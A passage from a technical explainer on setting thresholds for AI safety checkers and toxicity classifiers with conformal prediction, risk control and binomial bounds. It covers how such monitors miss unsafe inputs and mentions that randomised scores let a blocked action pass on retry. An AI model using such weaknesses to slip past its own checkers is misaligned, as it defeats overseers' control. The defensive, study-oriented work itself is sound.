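*Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (Bashari, Lotan and colleagues, 2025) describes a compromise between these options. It sets the threshold from the synthetic scores, within limits set by the ranks of the real scores. The general procedure matches each real score to a window of synthetic scores. For a plain miss, with 15 real cases, 1,000 synthetic ones, a 5% target and the paper's usual settings, the threshold is the lower of the 49th-lowest synthetic score and the lowest real score.

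If the synthetic cases are too easy, they score too high and the lowest real score becomes the threshold. The average miss rate is then 6.25%, the maximum for any synthetic data. If the synthetic cases match the real ones, the average miss rate is about 3.5%. If they are too hard, the threshold drops and false alarms rise.

The guarantee comes entirely from the 15 real cases and from raising the allowed miss rate from 5% to 6.25%. A developer could get the same guarantee without synthetic data by setting the threshold at the lowest real score. Good synthetic data make the miss rate vary less from one calibration set to the next.

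The guarantee also holds when the synthetic data depend on the real calibration cases, so a team may paraphrase its 15 incidents to make the 1,000 synthetic cases. The "synthetic" cases can also be real data from another source. In one experiment, Bashari and colleagues used an older medical survey to support calibration on a newer one. A team could similarly use unsafe actions from last year's agent to support calibration for this year's.

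The general version by Bashari and colleagues, from later in 2025, extends the idea to conformal risk control and to hypothesis tests. It needs an extra allowance ε, and for a checker it amounts to calculating three thresholds:

1. from the real cases at the target rate α
2. from the real cases at the looser rate α + ε
3. from the real and synthetic cases together at α

The method uses the middle of the three thresholds. With 30 real cases, α = 5% and ε = 5%, the first threshold is the lowest real score and the second is the third-lowest, so the pooled data can only move the final threshold within that range. The average miss rate is at most 10% even if the synthetic data are worthless, and it approaches 5% as they improve.

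One experiment applied this method to predicted protein structures, to withhold the parts likely to be wrong. With ten real proteins and a 5% target, ordinary calibration withheld everything. With 1,000 synthetic proteins and an allowance of ε = 5%, the new method withheld 85.6% of one example protein, and about 7% of that protein's parts were wrong but not withheld. This gain is modest and depends on the allowance. Ten cases can't support any target below 9.1%, so with a smaller ε, such as 3%, the looser threshold would also have withheld everything.

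Both methods require the few real cases to be a fair sample of future ones, so fifteen incidents that someone picked because they were memorable don't qualify.

### Searching for any miss

An average miss rate of 1% may not reassure a security team that wants to know whether any unsafe input gets through. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) try to answer this question with formal verification, which means proving that a property holds for every point in a region.

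They trained three toxicity classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each turns a text into a list of numbers x, and a final layer computes a weighted sum z = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b and converts it to a score between 0 and 1. The verification covers only this final layer. To define "harmful", they passed 10,000 records labelled harmful through each classifier and drew a box around the resulting points. If coordinate i ranges from lᵢ to uᵢ inside the box, the smallest possible sum is

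z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

A higher sum always gives a higher score, so if this corner scores above the threshold, every point in the box does too.

All three classifiers failed. Each scored some point below its threshold, whether the test used one large box or several small ones. This alone proves little about real inputs, since the corner of a box may not correspond to any text, and the method can't turn a point back into words. But Kezins and colleagues also checked the records themselves and found real texts below the threshold. The lowest-scoring one got 0.003 from the Llama classifier, whose threshold was 0.80. That text is enough to show that the Llama classifier fails for a single box around all the records, because the box contains it.

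The same Llama classifier caught 100 of 100 harmful texts in an ordinary test. The two results are compatible because the threshold of 0.80 was the lowest score among those 100 texts, and a new text from the same source has a 1 in 101 chance of scoring lower. We should expect about 100 misses among 10,000 such texts.

They also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the harmful points and calculated the share of each distribution above the threshold, which was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These are again average rates, and they depend on how well the distributions fit. BERT caught 86 of 100 harmful texts at the same threshold, far more than the calculated 55%. At a lower threshold of 0.13, its calculated share was 100%, although one of the records used in the calculation scored 0.070.

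The harmful records come from ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset, and Kezins and colleagues do not report relabelling them. Some low scores may therefore come from mislabelled records, though the two examples they print contain crude stereotypes. They also note that a kind of harm missing from the records gets no certificate, so verification still requires representative examples.

### The claim that survives

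When the examples are not representative, a correctly calculated bound still holds for the population they came from. For the 300 prompts, calibrated by seed, the developer could write:

> On average, the checker passes at most 5% of the attack prompts that this red team would produce from new seeds under the same instructions. The average is over calibration sets and new cases, counting one random version of each seed.

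A single unsafe example that the classifier misses shows that false negatives exist, however the examples were sampled. But a search that finds no misses does not bound the false-negative rate.

A bound on the miss rate in deployment has to account for unsafe cases unlike any in the calibration set. If a share w of real unsafe cases belongs to kinds that the set lacks, and the rest are exchangeable with it, the average miss rate is at most (1 − w)α + w. With a target α of 5% and w = 20%, that is 24%. Lowering α to 1% only reduces the bound to 20.8%, so a better sample would help far more than a stricter target. Estimating w takes at least some labelled cases from deployment, because it can't be done from the calibration set alone.

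## Setting a threshold that bounds the average miss rate

Once the developer has a set of unsafe actions she is willing to treat as exchangeable with future ones, she can compute the threshold in a few lines of code.

1. Freeze the checker and fix the target rate α.
2. Score the n₁ unsafe calibration actions and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Calculate k = ⌊α(n₁ + 1)⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down.
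4. Set t to the k-th lowest score and flag every new action with s ≥ t. If k is 0, flag everything.

Step 2 should exclude training examples because a checker usually scores them higher than new unsafe actions, so including them would make the threshold too high.

In the running example, n₁ = 99 and α = 5%, so k = 5. Suppose the six lowest scores are 0.07, 0.12, 0.18, 0.21, 0.26 and 0.30. Then t = 0.26, and the checker misses the four calibration actions that score below it. A ready-made percentile function may give a different threshold. For example, the default one in the Python library NumPy interpolates between neighbouring scores and would return 0.296. That threshold misses five calibration actions, and its average miss rate on new actions is between 5% and 6%.

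### Why the bound holds

The checker misses a new unsafe action only if the action's score is below t, the fifth-lowest of the 99 calibration scores. In that case, at most four calibration scores are at or below the new score. Adding the new score to the calibration scores makes 100, and at most five of these, including the new score itself, are at or below it.

At most five scores in any list of 100 can have that property, because the sixth-lowest score has six scores at or below it, and every higher score has at least as many. Exchangeability makes the new action equally likely to be any of the 100, so the chance that its score has the property is at most 5/100. For other sample sizes and targets, the same argument gives a bound of k/(n₁ + 1), which is at most α because k was rounded down.

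The "+1" counts the new action, which also has a place in the ranking. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues gives an equivalent correction, which picks the threshold from the observed miss rate but lowers the target from α to α − (1 − α)/n₁. For 99 cases and α = 5%, the lowered target is 4.04%, or four misses.

If no scores tie, the average miss rate is exactly k/(n₁ + 1), so rounding costs less than one rank.

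### Ties

The proof doesn't assume distinct scores, so the bound still holds when there are ties, but ties can make it very conservative. Suppose the checker is a language model that rates each action from 0 to 10 in whole numbers, and that of the 99 unsafe actions, two score 1, twenty-two score 2 and the rest score higher. The fifth-lowest score is 2. Flagging every action that scores 2 or more misses only two of the 99, which is well under the allowance and probably causes many false alarms.

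When scores are tied, the choice between "≥" and ">" in the code also makes a large difference. If the checker flagged only scores above 2, it would miss 24 of the 99.

The simplest remedy is to use a finer score. The developer could also add a tiny random number to every score, both in calibration and in use, which restores the exact 5%. But the checker might then block an action once and pass the same action on the next attempt, so someone could get a blocked action through by retrying.

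### The threshold as a conformal prediction set

This procedure is split conformal prediction applied to the unsafe class. In the usual presentation, a high conformal score means that a label fits a case badly. The prediction set contains every label whose score is at most the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th lowest calibration score (the brackets now mean rounding up). For the label "unsafe", the natural conformal score is the negative of the checker's score. With 99 cases, the 95th-lowest negated score belongs to the action with the fifth-lowest original score, so both presentations give the same cut-off.

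There is also a version in terms of hypothesis tests. For each new action, calculate

p = (1 + number of unsafe calibration scores at or below the new score) / (n₁ + 1).

This is a p-value for the hypothesis that the action comes from the same population as the unsafe ones. The checker passes the action only if p ≤ α, so it treats every action as unsafe unless the score is low enough to reject that hypothesis.

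### The general formula

Conformal risk control replaces the yes-or-no miss with a loss Lᵢ(t), a number for how badly the checker does on case i at threshold t. If B is the largest possible loss, the developer picks the highest t for which

(L₁(t) + … + Lₙ(t) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

If no threshold qualifies, she flags everything. For a plain miss, the loss is 1 when s < t and 0 otherwise, and B = 1. With 99 cases, the condition becomes (misses + 1)/100 ≤ 5%, which allows four misses, so t is again the fifth-lowest score. The formulas given earlier for CORA and for prompts grouped by seed are special cases too.

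In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the average loss on a new case is then at most α, under these conditions:

- The n calibration cases and the new one are exchangeable.
- No case's loss ever rises when the threshold falls.
- No loss exceeds B, which has to be finite and known.
- Flagging everything brings every loss down to α or lower.

They also need a continuity condition, which a plain miss meets as long as the checker flags scores equal to t.

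The proof compares the developer's threshold with t*, the highest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases, including the new one, is at most α. The developer can't calculate t* because she doesn't know the new case's loss, so she uses B, the largest possible loss, in its place. Any threshold that meets her stricter condition also meets the condition for t*, so her threshold can't be higher than t*. Losses never rise as the threshold falls, so the new case's loss at her threshold is no greater than at t*.

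The threshold t* depends on the n + 1 cases as a group, not on which of them is new. By exchangeability, the new case's expected loss at t* equals the average loss over the whole group, which is at most α by the definition of t*.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also show that the average loss is at least α − 2B/(n + 1) if the cases are independent, losses are never negative, and no case's loss has a positive chance of jumping at any particular threshold fixed in advance. With 99 cases, B = 1 and a 5% target, the average loss is between 3% and 5%. For plain misses, the gap between the target and the lower limit is at most half as wide, so the range is 4% to 5%. The 2 in the general formula can't be replaced by a smaller number, because for some losses the average comes arbitrarily close to the lower limit.

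### Graded losses

Some cases contain several violations. For example, a checker that flags passages that seem to reveal a password might catch three of the four passwords in an outgoing document. A natural loss is the share missed, here 0.25. This loss never exceeds 1, and lowering the threshold can't increase it, because a lower threshold only adds flagged passages.

With 99 calibration documents, each revealing at least one password, and a 5% target, the losses can total at most 4, as when the checker misses every password in four documents or a quarter of the passwords in sixteen. If the developer instead counted a document as a full miss whenever any password got through, only four documents could contain a miss. The graded loss therefore allows a higher threshold and fewer false alarms, but it is a poor choice when leaking one password is as harmful as leaking all of them. As a compromise,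 she can set the loss to 1 when the checker misses more than, say, a fifth of the passwords in a document, and to 0 otherwise, which bounds how often that happens.

This is an average over documents, so a document with one password counts as much as a document with forty, and the result can differ from the share of all passwords missed. *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (Hulsman, Comte and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a system that looks for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous, in lung scans. If the system finds 9 of 10 nodules in one scan and 1 of 2 in another, it has found 83% of all the nodules but averages 70% per scan. Tuning the threshold on the pooled figure can hide poor results for patients with few nodules.

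Losses can also reflect severity, but a larger maximum loss B raises the lowest target the developer can meet. If a missed database deletion counts as 10 and every other miss as 1, the B/(n + 1) term alone is 0.10 with 99 calibration cases. The developer can't meet any target below 0.10 without flagging everything, even if the checker misses nothing in calibration.

### The original experiments

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, all with graded losses between 0 and 1. For each task, they randomly split the data 1,000 times, each time calibrating on one part and measuring the loss on the other. The last column of the table is α − 2/(n + 1), calculated from their lower bound.

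| Task | Loss | n | Target | Mean loss | Standard deviation | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining gut polyps in images | Share of polyp pixels missed | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.0987 | 0.0114 | 0.0980 |
| Listing the objects in a photo (MS COCO) | Share of object types missed | 4,000 | 0.10 | 0.0996 | 0.0052 | 0.0995 |
| Classifying photos within a tree of categories (ImageNet) | Distance from the true category | 30,000 | 0.05 | 0.0499 | 0.0011 | 0.0499 |
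| Answering factual questions | Lack of word overlap with a correct answer | 2,500 | 0.30 | 0.2996 | 0.0150 | 0.2992 |

All four means fall between the lower limit and the target, so the method's average error was close to the maximum allowed. The polyp images came from five public collections, and each split left 781 for testing. MS COCO has 80 types of object, and each split left 1,000 photos for testing.

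These experiments are a good check on the mathematics and the code, but they don't test the main assumption, that the calibration and test cases are exchangeable. Randomly splitting one pool of data in two guarantees that they are.

The standard deviations show how much a single split can differ from the average. On a polyp split two standard deviations above the mean, the classifier would miss about 12% of the polyp pixels. Some of that spread comes from the limited number of test images, and some from calibration sets that are unrepresentative by chance, which only a confidence guarantee addresses.

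### Losses that move both ways

The proof fails if lowering the threshold can increase the loss on a case. Suppose the developer wants to control a combined loss that counts 1 for each miss and 0.2 for each false alarm. Lowering t reduces the loss on unsafe actions but raises it on safe ones. Her threshold is still no higher than t*, but the loss on a new case may now be greater than it would be at t*. The same problem could affect misses when people review the flagged actions, because a lower threshold gives reviewers a longer queue and they may approve an unsafe action they would otherwise have caught.

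Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the bound can fail by almost any amount if losses don't move in one direction as the threshold changes. In their example, each case's loss at each threshold is randomly 0 or 1, independently of the others, except at one fallback threshold where every loss is 0. Suppose there are 99 cases, a 10% target and 1,000 thresholds besides the fallback, each with a true average loss of 20%. None of the 1,000 meets the target, but each has about a 0.27% chance of appearing to, which requires nine or fewer losses among the 99 cases. The chance that at least one appears to meet the target is 93%, and the procedure then selects such a threshold. Otherwise it uses the fallback, so the average loss is 18.6%, nearly twice the target. This can't happen when losses move in one direction, because losses at neighbouring thresholds then rise and fall together, so the 1,000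 thresholds don't provide 1,000 separate chances of a misleadingly low result.

One repair is to replace each loss with the worst loss at that threshold or any lower one. The new loss never decreases as the threshold rises, so the theorem applies as long as its other conditions hold. However, this can make the loss too large to be useful. In the total-cost example, every safe action raises a false alarm at some low enough threshold, so it would count as 0.2 at every threshold. If 99% of actions are safe, the average could never fall below 0.198. The repair only helps when the original loss already moves nearly in one direction. Newer methods accept other losses but require an extra allowance. In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026), the allowance depends on how much one case can change the result. In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi,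 Li and Guo, 2026), it depends on the number of candidate thresholds.

### Is it any different from reading a threshold off a curve?

Most developers already plot the observed miss rate against the threshold and choose the highest threshold that meets the target. Hulsman and colleagues concede that conformal risk control adds little to this in practice. They call its correction negligible for moderately sized samples and the differences between the resulting thresholds "often minor".

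For plain misses, the two thresholds are either identical or one rank apart. The table compares them at a 5% target, assuming no ties.

| Unsafe calibration cases | Misses allowed, curve | Average miss rate, curve | Misses allowed, conformal | Average miss rate, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 9.1% | flags everything | 0% |
| 20 | 1 | 9.5% | 0 | 4.8% |
| 50 | 2 | 5.9% | 1 | 3.9% |
| 99 | 4 | 5.0% | 4 | 5.0% |
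| 100 | 5 | 5.9% | 4 | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 5.1% | 49 | 5.0% |

At the running example's sample size, the correction changes nothing, because five misses in 99 is already just over 5%. In general, the curve's average miss rate exceeds the target by at most (1 − α)/(n₁ + 1). To keep the excess below a tenth of the target, a developer needs roughly 10/α unsafe cases, which is about 200 for a 5% target, 1,000 for 1% and 10,000 for 0.1%. The objection is right about the miss rate when samples are that large, but wrong when there are only a few dozen unsafe cases or the target is very strict.

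The word "minor" makes the lung-scan results sound more reassuring than they are. Hulsman and colleagues formed four sets of scans by how many of four radiologists had marked a nodule, and used half of each set for calibration. They set a target of finding 90% of nodules for both methods and averaged the results over repeated random splits.

| Radiologists who marked the nodule | Calibration scans (about) | Found per scan, curve | Found per scan, conformal | False positives per scan, curve | False positives per scan, conformal |
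|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 138 | 89.7% | 90.7% | 46.6 | 118.4 |
| At least 2 | 98 | 90.1% | 90.7% | 7.4 | 14.2 |
| At least 3 | 49 | 91.7% | 91.4% | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| All 4 | 41 | 90.5% | 91.4% | 2.2 | 2.8 |

The detection rates differ by at most about one percentage point, but in the first row that one point comes with about 72 extra false positives per scan. The model was trained on nodules that at least three radiologists had marked, and it barely detects those that only one had marked, so finding a few more of them means accepting many more low-scoring candidates.

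The finite-sample correction can't be the only cause of these gaps. It is largest in the smallest sets, where conformal risk control must reduce the observed loss to about 8% instead of 10%, but the false positives differ most in the largest sets. In the third row, the conformal method has slightly fewer false positives, although the correction alone could only have lowered the threshold. This is probably because the curve method pooled all nodules while the conformal method averaged over scans, so they targeted different quantities. The comparison therefore can't show how many false positives the correction adds.

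A developer can measure the increase in false alarms on her own checker by moving t down one rank and counting how many more safe calibration actions it flags.

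## Setting a threshold that holds with stated confidence

The developer ships only one threshold, t = 0.26. Before she can promise her customers anything about it, she needs to know how much its true miss rate can differ from the 5% average.

### How the true miss rate varies

The percentile of an unsafe score is the share of all unsafe actions that score below it. If the scores are independent and don't tie, their percentiles are independent random numbers distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores. A threshold's true miss rate is its percentile, so a threshold set at the j-th lowest of n₁ unsafe scores has a true miss rate equal to the j-th lowest of n₁ such random numbers. Angelopoulos and colleagues show in their textbook that this quantity follows a Beta(j, n₁ + 1 − j) distribution.

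In the running example, this is the Beta(5, 95) distribution mentioned earlier, which has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points.

The developer can calculate the chance of exceeding a target α by counting. The true miss rate exceeds α exactly when fewer than j of the n₁ percentiles are at or below α. Each percentile has probability α of being that low, so

P(true miss rate > α) = P(Bin(n₁, α) ≤ j − 1),

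where Bin(n₁, α) is the number of heads in n₁ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α. To get a confidence guarantee, she picks the largest j for which this probability is at most δ. If even j = 1 fails, she has to flag everything.

The table applies the formula to her 99 cases. The last column gives the miss rate that the threshold has a 5% chance of exceeding.

| Rank j | Threshold | Misses allowed | Average miss rate | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5% | 95% limit |
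|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0 | 1% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 1 | 2% | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 0.18 | 2 | 3% | 12.2% | 6.2% |
| 4 | 0.21 | 3 | 4% | 26.5% | 7.6% |
| 5 | 0.26 | 4 | 5% | 44.5% | 9.0% |

Setting δ = 5% gives j = 2, which lowers the threshold from 0.26 to 0.12. The checker may then miss one calibration action instead of four. Choosing δ = 10% would give the same threshold, because j = 3 has a 12.2% chance of failure.

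The guarantee still holds when scores are tied, because ties can only lower the miss rate at a given rank. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* proves this and proves that the formula is exact when the scores are continuous.

### The Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm

Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, derived the same rule for problems where one kind of error is much worse than the other. The Neyman-Pearson approach, borrowed from hypothesis testing, caps the rate of the worse error and minimizes the rate of the other within that limit. They call their algorithm an umbrella because it works with any classifier that outputs a score. It trains on half of the examples from the class to be protected and sets the threshold by rank on the other half. It can repeat this over several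 random splits and take a majority vote, but the proof covers only a single split.

They tested the usual practice on 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 points each, with about half the points in the protected class and scores drawn from two overlapping bell curves. On each dataset, they chose the threshold whose observed error on the protected class just met a 5% target. Only about half of these thresholds had a true error below 5%. Five-fold cross-validation did no better, because with no model to train, averaging the five folds roughly gives back the overall observed rate. The umbrella algorithm kept the true error below 5% in at least 95% of the datasets.

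They also applied the algorithm to forecasts of state-led mass killings, where only 60 of 6,365 observations were followed by a killing. Holding out half of the 60 leaves 30 for setting the threshold. They plotted the limit on missed killings against the range of false-alarm rates at each rank, and suggested a limit of 20%, at 90% confidence, for a user who wants false alarms below 40%. To meet that limit at that confidence, the threshold can miss at most two of the 30 cases.

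Choosing the target this way weakens the guarantee. Each limit on such a plot holds at the stated confidence for a rank fixed beforehand. If a user picks a rank after looking at the whole plot, the calibration scores influence the choice, so the chance of failure can be higher than stated. To keep the stated confidence, the user would need fresh calibration data or limits that hold at every rank simultaneously.

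### Clopper-Pearson limits

The exact binomial limits in earlier sections come from a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, which gives an upper limit on the miss rate of a fixed threshold. If the threshold misses x of n₁ unsafe cases, the limit is the largest true miss rate p for which P(Bin(n₁, p) ≤ x) is at least δ. One miss in 99 gives a limit of 4.7% and two give 6.2%, matching the table above. The rank rule fixes the target limit first, so it picks the highest threshold whose Clopper-Pearson limit is within that target.

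*On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (Coppola and Mazo, 2025) argues that several safety certificates for control systems have confused a guarantee about the calibration procedure with one about a particular threshold. Suppose a checker outputs only 0 or 1 and wrongly scores 8% of unsafe actions as 0. Applied to 99 cases with j = 2, the rank rule sets the threshold at 0, which flags everything, whenever the checker misses two or more of them. That happens in 99.75% of calibration sets. In the other 0.25%, it sets the threshold at 1, which misses 8% of unsafe actions. The guarantee of "at most 5%, with 95% confidence" is true of the procedure, but only because the procedure nearly always flags everything. It would be wrong to conclude that a threshold of 1 has a 95% chance of meeting the target, because its miss rate is always 8%.

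Coppola and Mazo go slightly too far in concluding that the conformal method can't provide a valid confidence interval for the miss rate. The developer has a valid upper limit if she reads it as 5% when the rule leaves the checker usable and as 100% when it flags everything. This limit is cruder than Clopper-Pearson, which gives a different limit for each number of misses. They also point to a published certificate that violated the requirement to fix the targets before seeing the calibration data, an error that matters more in practice.

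For a checker that is already in use at a fixed threshold, the Clopper-Pearson limit on fresh cases is the right tool.

### Why a separate bound at each threshold is enough

A Clopper-Pearson limit is valid for one threshold fixed in advance, yet the rank rule in effect compares all 99 scores and keeps the best one that passes. A search like that normally needs a correction for the number of thresholds tried, but Bates and colleagues show why this one doesn't.

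Let t* be the highest threshold whose true miss rate is at most α. Assume for simplicity that the miss rate changes smoothly with the threshold, so that it equals α at t*. The developer doesn't know t*, but it depends only on the checker and the population, not on her calibration set. Suppose she starts at the lowest threshold and moves up, stopping as soon as the upper limit exceeds α.

If she ends up with a true miss rate above α, she must have gone past t*, because the miss rate never falls as the threshold rises. So t* must have passed the test, which means its upper limit was below its true miss rate. With a valid 95% limit, that happens at most 5% of the time. Only the limit at t* has to be right, however many thresholds she checks.

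Bates and colleagues call the result a risk-controlling prediction set, where "risk" means the average loss. When the loss is simply whether a positive is missed, and the procedure uses the exact binomial limit, it gives the same threshold as the rank rule. It also works with graded losses, as long as lowering the threshold never increases them.

Without that condition the argument fails, because a threshold above t* could have an acceptable error rate and one below it an unacceptable rate. This was the gap in Uddin and Bauer's routing guarantee, since the failure rate among the queries passed can both rise and fall as the threshold increases. *Learn then Test*, by Angelopoulos and colleagues, removes the need for the condition by testing thresholds in an order fixed beforehand and stopping at the first one that fails. The same approach can be extended to control two error rates together.

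### Exact binomial, Hoeffding and Hoeffding-Bentkus bounds

The exact binomial calculation works only when each example is either missed or caught. If the loss can also fall in between, like the share of passwords missed in a document, the developer needs an inequality that holds for any loss between 0 and 1.

The simplest is Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the upper limit

observed average loss + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

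With 99 cases and δ = 5%, the second term is 12.3 percentage points. It doesn't depend on how many cases the checker misses, so this bound can't support a 5% target even when there are no misses.

A tighter version of Hoeffding's inequality takes the observed rate into account. If the true average loss is α, the chance of observing an average of r or less, for r below α, is at most

exp(−n [r ln(r/α) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − α))]).

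Bentkus's inequality bounds the same chance by e ≈ 2.718 times the corresponding binomial probability. The Hoeffding-Bentkus bound is the smaller of this bound and the tighter Hoeffding bound. For one miss in 99 and a true rate of 5%, the tighter Hoeffding bound is 8.8% and Bentkus's is 10.5%, while the exact probability is 3.9%. The Hoeffding-Bentkus bound would therefore reject a threshold with one miss at δ = 5% and accept it at δ = 10%.

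The next table shows how many misses each method allows at a 5% target, with δ = 5% for the three confidence bounds.

| Method | 99 unsafe cases | 1,000 unsafe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average guarantee, for comparison | 4 | 49 |
| Exact binomial | 1 | 38 |
| Hoeffding-Bentkus | 0 | 35 |
| Simple Hoeffding | flags everything | 11 |

A developer who uses the simple Hoeffding bound for plain misses wastes most of her allowance. The Hoeffding-Bentkus bound wastes much less, but she still has no reason to prefer it when every loss is 0 or 1.

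By contrast, a normal approximation is too lenient. On 99 cases it would allow two misses, with a true failure probability of 12.2% instead of 5%. If there were no misses, it would set the upper limit on the false-negative rate at zero. Bates and colleagues simulated each bound a million times per setting and found that the normal approximation often failed to reach its stated confidence when the true error rate was small, unless the sample was large.

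For graded losses, requiring high confidence greatly reduces the total loss allowed. In the password example, the average guarantee let the losses of 99 documents add up to 4, while the Hoeffding-Bentkus bound at 95% confidence allows only about 0.69. Part of the reason is that the bound doesn't account for how much the losses vary. If every document had a loss of exactly 0.03, a sample of 99 would be strong evidence that the true average is near 0.03, but the bound would be the same as for a mixture of zeros and ones with the same average.

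Bates and colleagues therefore recommend a bound by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas for graded losses. It works like a betting game in which a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets, case by case, that the losses will come in below some value R. If the true average loss is R, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. Reaching 1/δ is evidence that the true average is below R, so the upper limit is the smallest R at which the gambler reaches it. When the losses vary little, the gambler can bet more aggressively, which makes the limit tighter.

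All of these bounds need a known maximum loss. If a single loss could be arbitrarily large, no finite sample would give a useful limit without further assumptions.

### Fire and smoke alarms

Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, used the average guarantee, and the results show both its reliability on average and what a stricter promise would cost. The study took two public image detectors, YOLOv8n and YOLOv5s, and the 4,306 test images of a dataset called D-Fire. The detectors draw boxes around suspected fire or smoke and give each box a confidence. Sandireddy compared three ways of turning the boxes into one score per image:

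- the highest confidence of any box
- a "noisy-OR", which combines the three most confident boxes so that several weak ones can add up
- the highest confidence among boxes that cover at least 0.1% of the image

With the first score and a fixed threshold of 0.5, YOLOv8n missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke, and YOLOv5s missed 8.4%. Sandireddy then split the images in half at random 200 times, calibrated on the fire and smoke images in one half, and measured errors on the other. Each cell of the table gives the average miss rate followed by the average false-alarm rate.

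| Detector and score | 10% target | 5% target | 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n, highest box | 9.8%, 1.3% | 4.8%, 2.3% | 0.9%, 9.2% |
| YOLOv8n, noisy-OR | 9.9%, 1.0% | 4.8%, 1.9% | 0.9%, 8.4% |
| YOLOv8n, small boxes ignored | 9.9%, 1.5% | 4.9%, 3.0% | 0.9%, 19.1% |
| YOLOv5s, highest box | 9.9%, 0.8% | 4.9%, 1.4% | 0.9%, 6.9% |
| YOLOv5s, noisy-OR | 9.9%, 0.5% | 4.9%, 1.2% | 0.9%, 6.7% |
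| YOLOv5s, small boxes ignored | 9.9%, 0.8% | 4.9%, 1.9% | 1.0%, 21.9% |

Every average miss rate met its target, but Sandireddy also reports that the detection rate varied between splits with a standard deviation of about one percentage point, and that a single split can slightly exceed the target. At the 5% target, the average was 4.8% or 4.9%, so if the variation is roughly bell-shaped, more than 40% of the splits would have a measured miss rate above 5%. About half of the variance comes from the limited number of test images. The rest is real variation in the threshold, and a company that calibrated once would keep whichever threshold it got.

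Sandireddy leaves the Neyman-Pearson rule to future work, saying it needs more data. The rule could also use the same data with a lower threshold, which would add false alarms by an amount that depends on the sample size. With 1,000 fire and smoke images for calibration, guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence would lower the average miss rate from 5% to 3.9%. With 99 images, it would fall to 2%. On YOLOv8n with the first score, that would probably put the false-alarm rate between the 2.3% and 9.2% in the table, so there could be up to four times as many false alarms for the same nominal target.

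The false alarms rise steeply at strict targets because the detectors drew no box on some of the fire and smoke images. These images score zero, so only a threshold that flags every image would catch them. Ignoring small boxes made this worse, since some of the hardest images contain only a distant fire or a thin plume.

At the 5% target with the first score, the detectors detected over 99% of images with both fire and smoke but only about 91% to 92% of those with smoke alone.

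### The need for independent cases

The confidence guarantee requires lower thresholds. It also requires independent cases, a requirement that Tong and colleagues name as a limitation of their algorithm. The binomial formula treats 99 cases as 99 separate pieces of evidence. If the cases partly duplicate one another, the true miss rate varies more than the formula allows for.

In D-Fire, for example, several of the false alarms came from fixed hillside cameras, and two of the missed images were near-duplicates of each other. If many of the fire and smoke images come in such clusters, a 95% guarantee calculated from their number would be too optimistic.

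The earlier set of 300 red-team prompts, with ten versions of each of 30 seeds, shows how large the error can get when all versions of a seed score the same. If the developer treats the prompts as independent, the rule for a 5% target and δ = 5% allows eight misses and sets the threshold at the ninth-lowest score. That score comes from the lowest-scoring seed, so the threshold equals the lowest of 30 independent scores. Its true miss rate on new seeds exceeds 5% with probability 0.95³⁰, or 21%, about four times the failure probability she stated. If she had counted each seed as one case, she would have seen that 30 cases are too few to guarantee a 5% miss rate at this confidence without flagging everything.

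## Certifying very low miss rates from few unsafe examples

The developer's 99 unsafe actions are enough for a 5% miss-rate target. If a customer asks for 1% or 0.1% instead, 99 may be so few that both threshold rules must flag every action.

### The smallest usable calibration set

Short of flagging everything, the most cautious threshold that either rule can choose is the lowest unsafe score in the calibration set. If no scores tie, a new unsafe action scores below it with probability 1/(n₁ + 1). An average guarantee therefore needs 1/(n₁ + 1) ≤ α, or

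n₁ ≥ 1/α − 1.

For a confidence guarantee, the binomial formula gives a probability of (1 − α)^n₁ that the true miss rate at the lowest score exceeds α. Keeping this probability at or below δ takes

n₁ ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

The table uses δ = 5%. Its last column gives the size at which the threshold can be the second-lowest score.

| Target miss rate | Average guarantee | Confidence guarantee | Confidence guarantee, one miss allowed |
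|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| One in a million | 999,999 | 2,995,731 | about 4.74 million |

The developer's 99 unsafe actions are just enough to meet a 1% miss-rate target on average, but she has to lower the threshold from 0.26 to 0.07, the lowest score among them. To promise a 1% miss rate with 95% confidence, she needs another 200 unsafe actions.

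With 18 cases and a 5% average target, the checker flags everything. A nineteenth case reaches the minimum size and raises the threshold to the lowest score, so a single example determines the threshold. If a reviewer mislabels a harmless file edit as unsafe and the checker scores it 0.01, the threshold is 0.01. A developer who wants to tolerate one such error can plan for the larger sizes in the last column.

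### The rule of three

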